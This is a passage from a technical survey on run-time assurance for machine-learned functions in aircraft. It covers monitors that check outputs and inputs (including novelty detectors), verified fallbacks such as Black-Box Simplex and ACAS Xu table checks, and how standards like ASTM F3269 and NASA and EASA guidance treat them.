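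Other rules prevent the system from acting when a pull-up would be harmful or unwanted. They apply during landing or aerial refuelling, if the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre, or if a subsystem that the system depends on has failed. Pilots can also choose a setting for low flying that has smaller safety buffers but gives less protection.

The F-16 record supports the architecture but not learned functions themselves, because the primary controller is a human. Pilots stay away from the ground when they can, so the monitor rarely has to act. A network trained to survey a field efficiently might fly along the edge of its safe set for hours. The proof covers that case too, but the record does not show how often such a network would trigger the backup, or whether the aircraft would still get its work done.

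Flights with learned controllers may eventually supply that evidence. D'Urso (2026) reports in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* that the US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA are testing F-16s modified to fly under AI control, with a human supervising.

### Black-Box Simplex: a backup without a proof

The architecture described so far needs a backup controller that engineers have verified in advance, which may not exist for a complicated task. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. Both the primary controller and the backup are unverified, and the guarantee comes from a decision module that always keeps a sequence of commands it has already checked.

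At each step, the primary controller proposes one command. The backup controller then proposes a sequence that begins with that command and continues with commands that bring the vehicle to safety. The decision module simulates the sequence and accepts it only if it is permanently safe, meaning that the vehicle stays within its limits throughout and would remain within them if it repeated the last command forever. An accepted sequence replaces the stored one, and its first command goes to the vehicle. If the module rejects the sequence, or the check takes too long, the vehicle carries out the next command of the stored sequence.

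The safety proof is again by induction. The stored sequence is safe at the start, and the decision module replaces it only with another safe one, so the vehicle always has a safe plan, however badly both controllers perform. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the design does not interfere unnecessarily. If the primary controller's commands always leave a safe plan available, and the backup controller and decision module always find one when it exists, the module accepts every command from the primary controller.

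They tested the design on simulated groups of F-16s. The aircraft started evenly spaced around a circle, all flying towards its centre at 807 feet per second, and each had to reach the opposite side. The primary controller was an ordinary autopilot that flew straight across, which would have brought them all together in the middle. The learned functions were in the backup. They were neural networks that compress the rules of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, and issue advice such as "weak left" or "strong right". ACAS Xu was designed for two aircraft, so the researchers had each aircraft run it against every other. The decision module required a separation of 1,500 feet.

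| Aircraft | Smallest separation, networks alone | Smallest separation, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With three aircraft, the networks alone let aircraft come within 500 feet of each other, which counts as a near mid-air collision, and with 15 they let two aircraft collide. Black-Box Simplex kept the required distance in both cases. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent the aircraft on wide detours, while Black-Box Simplex let them fly much closer to their direct routes.

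These results show that a check on the aircraft's future path can make a system safe even when its learned part produces bad outputs. They are less convincing evidence that the check can run fast enough. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. Simulating one minute of flight for 15 aircraft would therefore take about 16 seconds on a single processor, but the controllers chose a new command every two seconds. Running the simulations in parallel would help. If a check finishes late, the aircraft returns to its stored sequence, so slow computing does not make it unsafe, but an aircraft that keeps doing this may never finish its task.

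### A model, a measurement and a written limit

The 15 simulated F-16s maintained the required separation with a margin of half a foot. That margin was enough because the aircraft behaved exactly as the decision module predicted. Real aircraft do not match predictions exactly, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid if the real system deviates significantly from the model.

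The double integrator shows that a small modelling error can make the calculated safe set unsafe. A car 2 units from the wall at a speed of 2 is on the edge of that set if the brakes deliver an acceleration of 1, as the model assumes. If they deliver only 0.8, the car needs 2.5 units to stop and hits the wall at a speed of about 0.9. The real safe speed at that distance is 1.8. In scenario d, the wind similarly differed from what the survey aircraft's designer had assumed.

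The usual remedy is to bound the errors and require safety for every error within those bounds. An implicit monitor then has to check all the paths the aircraft might follow. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven simulated robots with disturbances to their positions and velocities, and each check took about 2 milliseconds. But the robots' equations of motion are linear, and the researchers say the same computation is currently intractable for large nonlinear systems, including their own groups of F-16s.

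Every calculation above also depends on an accurate measurement of the aircraft's state. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a failed inertial navigation system, which could lead Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The F-16 therefore runs hardware and software checks for such failures, and Auto GCAS stays inactive when they find one. That prevents a harmful manoeuvre but leaves the pilot unprotected. After a Taiwanese F-16 crashed, a former F-16 instructor said in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that Auto GCAS takes its data from the mission computer, so it could not have acted if that computer had failed.

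Finally, someone has to write the limits as functions of the aircraft's state. This is easy for a geofence or for the ground, although a terrain database will not include a recently erected crane. It is harder when limits conflict. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence at the same time, one design that Hobbs and colleagues describe deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, and may cross the fence. The designer has to decide before the flight whether that is acceptable, based on what lies beyond the fence.

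For some learned functions, no check on the aircraft's state can be relied on to catch errors in time. When a network misreads a runway sign, the aircraft may be rolling slowly along the middle of a taxiway, well clear of every obstacle, with each φᵢ(x) well above zero. The monitor can check where the aircraft goes next, but by then the aircraft may already be turning onto the wrong runway.

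## The case for monitoring inputs

A test result for a learned function applies only to inputs like those in the test. Suppose a sign-reading network misreads 10 of 10,000 daylight images. Engineers then have good evidence of an error rate near 0.1% in daylight, but almost none about fog. If the aircraft taxis into fog, the evidence no longer applies, even if the network still reads every sign correctly. The case for an input monitor is that the aircraft should stop relying on the network at that point, because nobody has shown that it is safe to continue.

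Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, put this in statistical terms. Training and test data are always incomplete, so the error rate that engineers measure before deployment may differ from the true one. If a fraction q of the images in service are unlike the test images, the true rate is

e = (1 − q) · e_test + q · e_new

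If a network has a tested error rate of 0.1%, but 2% of its images are unfamiliar and it misreads half of those, its true error rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the tested rate. More daylight tests would only make e_test more precise, whereas an input monitor reduces q. If the monitor rejected 90% of the unfamiliar images, the error rate on the images the network still handled would fall to about 0.2%.

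Conventional software also receives untested inputs, but engineers build it from a specification that defines the right output for those inputs. In the NASA paper *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe points out that a learned function has no such definition for inputs it has never processed, so any argument about them is at best statistical.

### Wrong estimates that look right

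An output monitor needs a rule to check the output against. Goodloe calls a sufficiently precise rule an "actionable specification". A geofence has one, so a monitor can check in flight that a learned autopilot stays inside it. There is no such specification for a network that recognises birds, because even gigabytes of labelled pictures do not define a hummingbird. Most learned perception functions also lack one, and engineers often choose machine learning for them because they cannot write the specification.

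Cai and Koutsoukos show in simulation that a car's learned braking system can fail when its inputs fall outside the training range. One network estimates the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and a second one brakes. The first network was trained on rain settings from 0 to 20, out of a maximum of 100, and its average test error was 0.56 metres. In one run the rain rose above 20, the error grew to almost 11 metres, and the car hit the one in front. The rain affected only the images, not the car's motion. A monitor that calculated the stopping distance from the same estimate would also have used the wrong distance.

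Landing by camera allows even less error. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026: *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*) trained a network to find the corners of a runway in an image. Other software can then calculate the aircraft's position from those corners. They say that an error of more than two pixels may shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the approach path. A runway outline that is two pixels off still looks like a runway outline, so the only sign of the error may be in the input image.

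### A novelty detector step by step

Cai and Koutsoukos built a detector that scores each camera image, compares the score with those of familiar images, and raises an alarm when evidence of novelty accumulates.

Before deployment, engineers need two sets of images from familiar conditions, one to train the detector and one to calibrate it. In the braking experiment, the detector was trained on the same 8,160 images as the distance network. Another 2,040 images from the same conditions were kept out of the detector's training and used for calibration.

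The researchers tried two ways of scoring an image. One uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. It trains only on familiar images, so it tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The score α is the squared difference between the original image z and the rebuilt image z′:

α = ‖z − z′‖²

The code has a random element, so the detector can rebuild the same image several times and get several scores. The other method uses a one-class network, which learns to map all the training images close to a single point c. Its score is the squared distance from c to the new image's position φ(z), ‖φ(z) − c‖².

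A raw score means little by itself, so the detector ranks it against the calibration scores. The result is a conformal p-value:

p = (number of calibration scores at least as high as α) / (number of calibration images)

If 5 of 100 calibration images scored at least as high as the new image, p is 0.05. A small p-value means that few calibration images look as strange as the new one.

The detector then combines several p-values into one number, M:

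M = ∫₀¹ ∏ₖ ε pₖ^(ε−1) dε

With ε fixed at 0.5, a p-value of 0.64 contributes a factor of 0.625, and a p-value of 0.01 contributes a factor of 5. The product therefore grows only if many p-values are small. If the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each factor averages exactly 1, like the return on a fair bet. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. The integral averages over all values of ε, so the designer does not have to choose one.

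Finally, the autoencoder version keeps a running sum over time:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + M(t−1) − δ)

The allowance δ pulls the sum S back towards zero while the images are familiar. The detector raises the alarm when S exceeds a threshold. Cai and Koutsoukos used the logarithm of M in their experiments because M can become very large.

The next table covers a sequence of seven frames from the survey aircraft's camera. All the numbers are invented. The detector has 100 calibration images and rebuilds each frame three times. The value of δ is 2, the alarm threshold is 20, and the sum uses M without the logarithm.

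| Frame | View | p-values | M | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fields | 0.60, 0.40, 0.80 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | Solar farm | 0.05, 0.10, 0.05 | 4.9 | 0 |
| 3 | Fields | 0.30, 0.20, 0.50 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 4 | Fields | 0.50, 0.70, 0.40 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | Thin haze | 0.04, 0.10, 0.05 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 6 | Thicker haze | 0.02, 0.05, 0.02 | 21.8 | 3.5 |
| 7 | Thicker haze | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 39.4 | 23.3 (alarm) |

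The solar farm in frame 2 is unfamiliar, but it appears in only one frame, so the sum rises to 2.9 and then falls back. The haze persists, so the sum passes the threshold in frame 7. Each S uses the previous frame's M, so the alarm comes one frame after the image that caused it.

In 200 simulated braking runs, the real detector raised an alarm in all 92 runs in which the rain exceeded the training range, after about a second on average. With the settings that Cai and Koutsoukos report, it gave at most two false alarms in the other 108 runs.

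### What the p-value guarantees

The guarantee concerns false alarms. If a new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its p-value has about a 1% chance of falling below 0.01. At 20 frames a second, a monitor that acted on single images would flag about 12 familiar frames every minute. That is too many, so the detector combines p-values before it raises an alarm.

There is no matching guarantee that the detector will flag an unfamiliar image. The false-alarm guarantee holds for any valid score, including a useless one. If the score were a random number unrelated to the image, familiar images would still get a p-value below 0.01 about 1% of the time, and so would images of thick fog. How well the detector flags unfamiliar images depends entirely on the trained network that produces the score, and engineers can only measure this by experiment.

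The guarantee also assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their statistics. Video breaks this assumption, because a frame showing a hedge usually follows another showing the same hedge. Cai and Koutsoukos recognise that M would keep growing over a long video even if every frame were familiar. Their autoencoder version avoids this by calculating M from several rebuilt copies of one frame. The one-class version uses a short window of recent frames, on the assumption that these differ mainly by random noise.

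Neither remedy fully restores the guarantee. The rebuilt copies all come from one original, so a single odd object can lower all their p-values at once. This happened in one of the familiar runs, when the autoencoder failed to rebuild a speed-limit sign accurately. The researchers also chose the alarm thresholds by searching for settings that gave an acceptable delay. The low number of false alarms is therefore an experimental result for those simulated roads, and the theorem does not guarantee it elsewhere.

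A p-value doesn't measure danger either. In a second experiment, with misleading lines painted on the road, the detector raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69.

### Novelty detection for airborne cameras

A small unfamiliar object on an airport surface is harder to detect than heavy rain, because the object changes only part of the image while rain changes all of it. In slides titled *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos reports a test on airport images from Boeing. The detector was trained on aircraft and ground vehicles, and people served as the unknown class. The test used 3,249 images of known objects and 1,135 of people.

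The detector reached an AUROC of about 0.85, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one about 85% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The slides also propose multiplying the rebuilding error at each point of the image by that point's influence on the network's output, so that unfamiliar details that have little effect on the output would count for less.

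Research in 2026 has concentrated on landing. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) put two input checks in front of a network that finds runways in images. The first checks the operational design domain, the set of conditions the network was designed for. It uses position and attitude from other sensors to check that the aircraft is on a normal approach, for example between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway with no more than 10 degrees of roll. These are ordinary rules that engineers can verify like any other software.

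The domain the designers defined also requires clear daylight, but the image data included no weather records, so the rules could not check for it. The researchers made 15 damaged versions of each of their 2,212 test images, with fog, blur, noise and other faults at three levels of severity. The damage did not change the recorded positions, so the first check could not detect any of it.

The second check, a novelty detector, is meant for such cases. It measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, edges and entropy (how varied the pixel values are). It rejects the image if any of the four is more extreme than in nearly all the training images. This is much simpler than an autoencoder, but the false alarms add up. If each test rejects 1% of familiar images, the four together may reject up to 4%.

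Dario and colleagues also found that training data can fall outside the intended domain. Only 7,868 (64%) of their 12,212 training images showed the aircraft within the approach limits, so they removed the rest before training. Had they kept them, a novelty detector would have treated approaches from outside the limits as normal. A designer therefore has to check the training data against the intended domain before using them to define what is normal.

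Valentin and colleagues monitor the landing network's internal state instead. This follows guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which identifies a network's input, output and internal representation of the situation as targets for monitoring. They split the network's internal activity into 512 features. Many respond to things that matter for landing, such as runway edges and threshold markings, while others respond to the visual style of a particular simulator or satellite map. Their monitor accepts an image only if enough useful features are active, because an image can look valid and produce a confident answer without activating them.

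With only 34 of the 512 features, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96. This is higher than the result on the airport images, but the task was different. The researchers made the unacceptable images by cropping the pictures so that all four runway corners were outside the frame. The result shows that the monitor can recognise a missing runway, but it may do less well when haze distorts a visible one. The AUROC also does not determine the rate of false switches, which depends on where the designer sets the threshold and how many images the monitor checks each second.

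### An input check that carries a proof

For some learned functions, engineers can prove in advance which inputs the network handles correctly. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system whose neural networks served as the backup in the F-16 simulations of Black-Box Simplex.

The standard version of ACAS Xu uses lookup tables. Once a second, the aircraft works out its distance from the other aircraft, the other aircraft's direction and relative heading, both speeds, and the time until the two lose vertical separation. The tables map these six numbers and the previous advisory to one of five advisories, such as "weak left" or "clear of conflict". The tables take up about 4 gigabytes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives the memory of a recent flight management computer as 512 megabytes. Neural networks can imitate the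 tables in far less space, but they get some of the entries wrong.

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, keep the network for the inputs where it is provably right and keep the tables for the rest. They first divide the possible inputs into boxes, each of which covers a small range of every input. For each box, a verification tool works out every advisory the network could give anywhere inside it. The box passes if

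decisions of the network ⊆ decisions of the tables

A fast tool handles the easy boxes, and slower, exact tools handle those for which it returns "unknown". For each network, the fast tool took about 15 minutes and the exact ones took two days or more. The designers store the boxes that fail, along with the matching part of the tables. In flight, a check module finds the box that contains the current inputs. If that box failed, the tables supply the advisory. Otherwise, the network does.

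This is an input monitor because it chooses without examining the network's output. It relies on a proof about every output the network can give in that box, not on a measure of how familiar the inputs are. It therefore provides the guarantee about missed errors that a novelty detector lacks.

The proof covers a simplified problem, which Damour and colleagues reduced from about 37 billion boxes to 304,000 by fixing both aircraft's speeds and considering only horizontal conflicts. They argue that the chosen speeds are the worst case most of the time, which is weaker than a proof for every speed. In 87% of the boxes, the tables allow only one advisory, so the network must match it exactly. In the others, it may give any advisory that the tables give somewhere in the box. The proof shows only that the network agrees with the tables, so the claim that aircraft will not collide still depends on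 the tables, which the authorities have already accepted as a standard.

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built open-source versions for two simplified systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They ran the networks on every grid point in the tables and stored each point where the answer was wrong.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
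| Grid points the network gets right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

A MiB is slightly more than a megabyte. The network in the second system is wrong on only 2.23% of points, but that is more than 800,000, and storing them in a table of exceptions takes over 99% of the system's memory.

Testing points is simpler than verifying boxes, but it proves less. A real aircraft's measurements usually fall between grid points, so the system rounds them to the nearest point before it looks up an answer. The original tables interpolate between points, so the system's answer can differ from theirs there. Damour and colleagues' boxes cover the space between points. The number of points is also a problem. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full operating range of ACAS Xu would need about 1.2 billion points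 for each part of the system, compared with 53,792 in their version for turns.

A designer may not need a neural network for this task. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, presents a way to compress the tables without changing any of their outputs.

### Why the proof does not extend to images

The method works for ACAS Xu because the network has only a few inputs. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) relies on the same fact. It adds a layer in front of the network that rounds each input, so that engineers can run the network on every possible combination of rounded values. Images have too many possible combinations to test this way. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size that Valentin and colleagues use, contains 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values,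 so the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits.

Verification tools that analyse the network's calculations don't have to try every input, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. With images, researchers often settle for a narrower property called local robustness. It requires that small changes to one particular image x₀ leave the network's answer N the same:

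‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ ⇒ N(x) = N(x₀)

Here δ is the largest change allowed. A network that misclassifies a runway sign, and still misclassifies it when a few pixels change, satisfies this property.

Engineers also have nothing to compare a network with when its inputs are camera images, and a faster computer would not solve this problem. The ACAS Xu tables give an accepted answer for every input, but no table gives the correct runway position for every possible image, so engineers cannot mark the regions where the network is right. They have to fall back on novelty detection and the experimental evidence for it.

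### From a broken assumption to a broken limit

A novelty alarm alone does not identify which safety claim is in doubt. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues start with the claim. Engineers prove before the mission that the vehicle will be safe if certain assumptions hold, then monitor those assumptions during the mission.

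Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. Some of its neural networks interpret sonar images, and another steers. The safety proof covers the steering network, but the sonar networks are too complex to include, so the researchers assume that those networks' errors stay within certain bounds. They then work out when each assumption matters.

| Assumption | Obstacle detected | No obstacle detected |
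|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's current state is among the starting states that the proof covers | Needed | Needed |
| The vehicle moves as the model predicts | Needed | Needed |
| The error in distance to the obstacle is small | Needed | Not needed |
| The errors in distance and heading to the pipeline are small | Needed | Needed |
| The detector has not missed an obstacle | Not needed | Needed |
| The detector has not reported a false obstacle | Needed | Not needed |

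The table follows the explanation in the paper. The paper's formula swaps the last two assumptions, apparently by mistake.

Each monitor estimates the probability that its assumption holds. If all the relevant assumptions hold, the proof applies and the vehicle is safe, so the probability that they all hold is a lower bound on the probability of safety. It is only a lower bound because the vehicle may stay safe even if an assumption fails.

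Suppose no obstacle is detected and the monitors give the four relevant assumptions probabilities of 99%, 98%, 97% and 99%. Multiplying these would be wrong if the failures were related, as they often are. Murky water, for example, can blur several sonar readings at once. The chances of failure add up to 7%, which is the most the combined risk can be whether or not the failures are related, so the vehicle is safe with a probability of at least 93%. Ruchkin and colleagues want to model the dependencies to get a tighter bound. Their position paper describes most of the monitors as plans. The bound also depends on each monitor's probabilities being accurate, which is hard to show for untested conditions.

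The same analysis would make a novelty detector more useful on the survey aircraft. Suppose the proof behind the fence monitor assumes a position error of less than 20 metres. While satellite navigation supplies the position, unfamiliar camera images do not affect that assumption, so the fence monitor can ignore the detector's alarm. If the aircraft has lost satellite navigation and a network estimates its position from the images, the same alarm means that the error may exceed 20 metres and the fence calculation may be wrong.

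Even then, the aircraft may not have to switch to the backup immediately. If its last reliable position was 800 metres from the fence, it would take 24 seconds at 25 metres per second to reach the trigger threshold, 200 metres inside the fence. It could use that time to look for a satellite signal, as long as the monitor started the countdown at the last reliable position and ignored the network's new estimates.

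## The case for using both and still assuring the learned function

A fence monitor cannot catch errors in the position estimate it relies on, and a novelty detector cannot show whether an unfamiliar image will lead to an unsafe command. A designer can use both, so that each covers some of what the other misses. Brat and Pai allow for this in their NASA report *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (2023), and add that the designer must still assure the learned function itself.

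The NASA report's recommendations to the US Federal Aviation Administration and standards bodies are preliminary and non-binding. They allow the monitor to observe any or all of the learned function's inputs, outputs and computation. Under F3269-21, a check on the function's inputs can only supplement a check on its outputs or on the aircraft's behaviour.

### What the monitor does not replace

ASTM wrote F3269-21 for functions that have not gone through the usual assurance process. A designer could pair the steering network with an assured fence monitor and backup, and give the authority little evidence of how the team trained and tested the network. Brat and Pai would not accept that, because they hold that run-time assurance "does not replace or eliminate" the assurance obligations of the function it monitors.

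Their reason is that the designer has to show the whole system is safe, and the network and its monitor may interact in hazardous ways that nobody predicted. Suppose a badly trained network keeps rolling the survey aircraft into steep turns near the fence. The monitor switches to the backup each time, but the backup has to roll out of a steep bank before it can turn the right way, and the recovery takes more room than the designer allowed. Evidence from the network's development makes such behaviour less likely, which gives the aircraft a second layer of defence.

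F3269-21 advises designers not to use run-time assurance as "a substitute for poor complex function design". Brat and Pai argue that assurance objectives are the basis for deciding whether a design is poor, so they read this advice as consistent with their position. But the advice is only a best practice, so a designer can ignore it and still meet every requirement.

Run-time assurance also loses part of its appeal under the NASA position. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can retrain the network without verifying the safety mechanism again. That remains true, but under Brat and Pai's principle the engineers would need new evidence about the retrained network.

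ASTM specifies an architecture and suggests techniques such as dynamic consistency checks. Brat and Pai leave the choice of technique to the applicant and the regulator, but they ask that the monitor keep working in the conditions that make the learned function fail. They also ask that operators record monitoring data so that analysts can look for early signs of trouble. These records would reveal repeated recoveries, a warning sign that F3269-21 no longer mentions.

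### Level C behind a level A monitor

In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues work out how much assurance the learned function would still need. Pai co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent second opinion. If the monitor, switch and backup must reach level A, current practice lets a designer who uses a monitor assure the learned function two levels lower, to level C, but no lower than that.

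The developers of the runway sign classifier already relied partly on architectural mitigation at level C. Fenn and colleagues warn that a designer can take credit for an architecture only once. If a designer used a monitor to lower a network's assurance level from A to C, then cited the same monitor to justify not meeting some level C objectives, the authority could reasonably object that the designer had counted the monitor twice.

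The reduction to level C has two further conditions. The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the learned function under all operating conditions, and no failure of the learned function may cause the monitor to fail. Engineers can in principle meet the second condition by keeping the monitor separate from the learned function. Fenn and colleagues doubt that engineers can achieve complete detection for a learned function, or even show that the function itself meets level C.

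Complete detection is hard wherever the monitor is placed. To monitor inputs, engineers must understand how the network turns inputs into outputs well enough to identify the inputs that will cause errors. Monitoring outputs doesn't require this understanding, but engineers must define a safe output without knowing which inputs produced it. A separate sensor, such as a light meter for a network trained in daylight, can check for conditions known to cause errors, but not unknown ones.

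Fenn and colleagues also examine the ACAS Xu design by Damour and colleagues, in which an input check selects either a network or the original tables. The network has to meet the same assurance level as the whole function because it is the only source of the advisory for every input the check assigns to it. Fenn and colleagues expect that designers of highly critical functions would have to combine this pattern with another, such as run-time assurance.

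In its guidance, EASA also asks for both monitors and evidence about the network. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, quote objectives that require the system to be able to check that its inputs stay within the specified range and distribution and its outputs within performance limits. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA also wants quantified bounds on how well the network generalises and evidence that it behaves stably throughout its operating domain. The applicant then decides whether the remaining risk calls for a further layer of protection. EASA treats such a layer as a supplement to the evidence about the network, whereas ASTM lets run-time assurance replace that evidence.

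### Combining two alarms

A system with two monitors needs a rule for when their alarms trigger the switch, and F3269 leaves that rule to the designer of the arbitrator. An OR rule triggers the switch when either monitor raises an alarm, while an AND rule requires alarms from both.

Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of dangerous situations that the two monitors miss, and f₁ and f₂ the shares of safe situations in which they raise a false alarm. If their errors are independent, then

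OR: missed = m₁m₂, false = f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂

AND: missed = m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂, false = f₁f₂

For an example with invented numbers, suppose the survey aircraft's input monitor misses 20% of dangerous situations and gives a false alarm in 5% of safe ones, while the output monitor misses 5% and gives a false alarm in 1%.

| Rule | Missed, out of 100 dangerous situations | False switches, out of 10,000 safe situations |
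|---|---|---|
| Input monitor alone | 20 | 500 |
| Output monitor alone | 5 | 100 |
| OR | 1 | 595 |
| AND | 24 | 5 |

The OR rule produces a fifth as many missed detections as the output monitor but about six times as many false switches. The AND rule almost eliminates false switches but produces more missed detections than either monitor alone, so it is hard to justify under a standard that requires detection and only recommends a low false-alarm rate. Brat and Pai also suggest that a more critical function may justify more false warnings, which favours OR.

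The OR rule's benefit depends on the two monitors failing independently. If the input monitor also misses all five situations that the output monitor misses, the OR rule still misses five and adds hundreds of false switches. This could happen if both monitors used the same camera.

Dario and colleagues tested an OR combination of three monitors on their runway-finding network. To the operating-domain check and the novelty detector, they added a monitor that records the range of activity in the network's last layer during correct detections and rejects a detection if the activity falls outside that range. The network made an error on about 20% of ordinary test images, under a strict standard for how closely its outline had to match the runway. The percentages below follow from their results.

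| Monitor | Images with errors that it rejected | Correct images that it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 23% | 20% |
| Novelty | 20% | 19% |
| Internal activity | 20% | 8% |
| All three, OR rule | 48% | 39% |

On these images, the operating-domain check and the novelty detector did little better than random rejection, which would remove the same share of errors and correct answers. The combination caught about half of the errors but also rejected more than a third of the correct answers, and Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

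The tests on damaged images give a better reason to combine monitors. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The internal-activity monitor, which was the most selective on ordinary images, caught only about 6% of those errors, while the novelty detector rejected every image.

### Giving the output monitor the last word

An input alarm can restrict the learned function instead of triggering the switch. Suppose the survey aircraft's fence threshold is normally 200 metres inside the fence. When the camera images become unfamiliar, the system could move the threshold to 400 metres and slow the aircraft from 25 to 20 metres per second, if it can fly safely at that speed. Slowing down shortens the backup's turn radius from about 110 metres to 71. The network continues the survey, and the fence monitor can still trigger the switch at any time.

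With this arrangement, a false novelty alarm leaves a strip of field unsurveyed and wastes some time, which is a much smaller loss than ending the flight. If the monitor misses a novel input, the aircraft is still as safe as it would be with the fence monitor alone. This all assumes that the aircraft has an assured position. If the position comes from the camera images, the input alarm has to start the backup early, while the last reliable position still leaves enough room, and the backup has to fly without the network's estimate.

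The adjustment should only increase the safety margin. Fenn and colleagues discuss a scheme from self-driving car research that replaces an uncertain estimate with a worst-case value but can accept more uncertainty when the situation seems less risky. They say that reducing margins to improve performance conflicts with aviation's fail-safe principles, because the designer would also have to show that the aircraft is safe at every smaller margin. On the survey aircraft, unfamiliar images could therefore justify raising the threshold from 200 metres to 400, but familiar images alone would not justify lowering it to 100.

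### NASA's many monitors

In NASA's Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), a larger set of monitors can share control of one aircraft. In their slide presentation *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook and Skoog say EVAA grew out of their work on automatic ground collision avoidance for fighters. They also say ASTM set up its working group to capture the EVAA concept, which became the first edition of F3269.

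EVAA has separate monitors for hazards such as the ground, other aircraft and airspace boundaries, and a system for forced landings. To intervene, a monitor requests a manoeuvre and reports the consequence at stake. A component called the Moral Compass selects the request with the most serious consequence, following rules about when safety comes before the mission and when human life comes before the aircraft. Suppose the survey aircraft is three seconds from the fence and six seconds from hitting a crewed aircraft. EVAA's approach would give priority to avoiding the crewed aircraft, whereas a system that dealt with the most urgent danger first would turn away from the fence.

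In EVAA, an integrity manager replaces ASTM's Input Manager. It checks the health of the system and the consistency of its data, and a second switch allows the safety monitors to keep working in an emergency. EVAA combines monitoring of the aircraft's state with checks on data, but those checks do not measure how similar the data are to a learned function's training data. The slides show the equipment on an HQ-90, an uncrewed aircraft weighing up to 115 pounds. They provide a useful design for arbitration but report no test results for EVAA, so they don't show how often it picks the right manoeuvre.

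### DLR's flights over mannequins

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has flight data for a combination of input monitors. Torens and colleagues built a prototype, the Safe Operation Monitor, for an air taxi that must not land if people are on its landing pad. A network checks images from a downward-facing camera for people. One monitor checks that the aircraft is inside its geofence, between 20 and 50 metres high, and flying at no more than 10 metres per second, with the camera within 10 degrees of vertical. Another measures the four image properties that Dario and colleagues later used in their novelty detector.

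A safety switch accepts the network's answer only if neither monitor raises an alarm, which is an OR rule. The image monitor can apply the same rule to its four measurements, or combine them into a single distance from the training data that accounts for their correlations. The combined distance can detect an unusual combination of values even if each value is normal by itself.

In October 2022, the team flew a six-rotor drone 12 times at an airfield near Cochstedt, with mannequins on the ground for 11 of the flights. On some flights they deliberately broke the limits, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. They labelled 587 of the 6,993 images by hand to measure the network's performance.

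| | All labelled images | Images within the operating limits |
|---|---|---|
| Detections that were correct | 74% | 96% |
| People the network found | 51% | 87% |

The operating limits clearly separated conditions where the network worked well from those where it worked badly. The size of the improvement depends on how many flights broke the limits, a number the researchers chose. Even within the limits, the network missed 13% of the people, and on a real landing each miss could put someone in danger.

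For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the images. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge score never rose above 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 in the flights within the limits. This one simple measurement was enough to detect the fault, but the team tested only one kind of blur. The monitors added warnings to a video for an operator on the ground. They were not connected to the autopilot, so the flights did not test whether a backup would have taken over in time.

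### Pairing reachability with statistics

Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems*, propose a framework for both design-time and run-time assurance. Before flight, engineers test the learned function in simulators with different levels of detail. In flight, monitors based on reachability and statistics guard a learned decision-making function. Reachability analysis calculates which states the aircraft could reach, so a monitor can check them against the limits, while statistical methods estimate what is likely.

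The framework's modules are loosely coupled, so different teams can develop them with different methods. This makes the two kinds of evidence easier to combine, but someone still has to show that the modules work together safely.

### More monitors, more to assure

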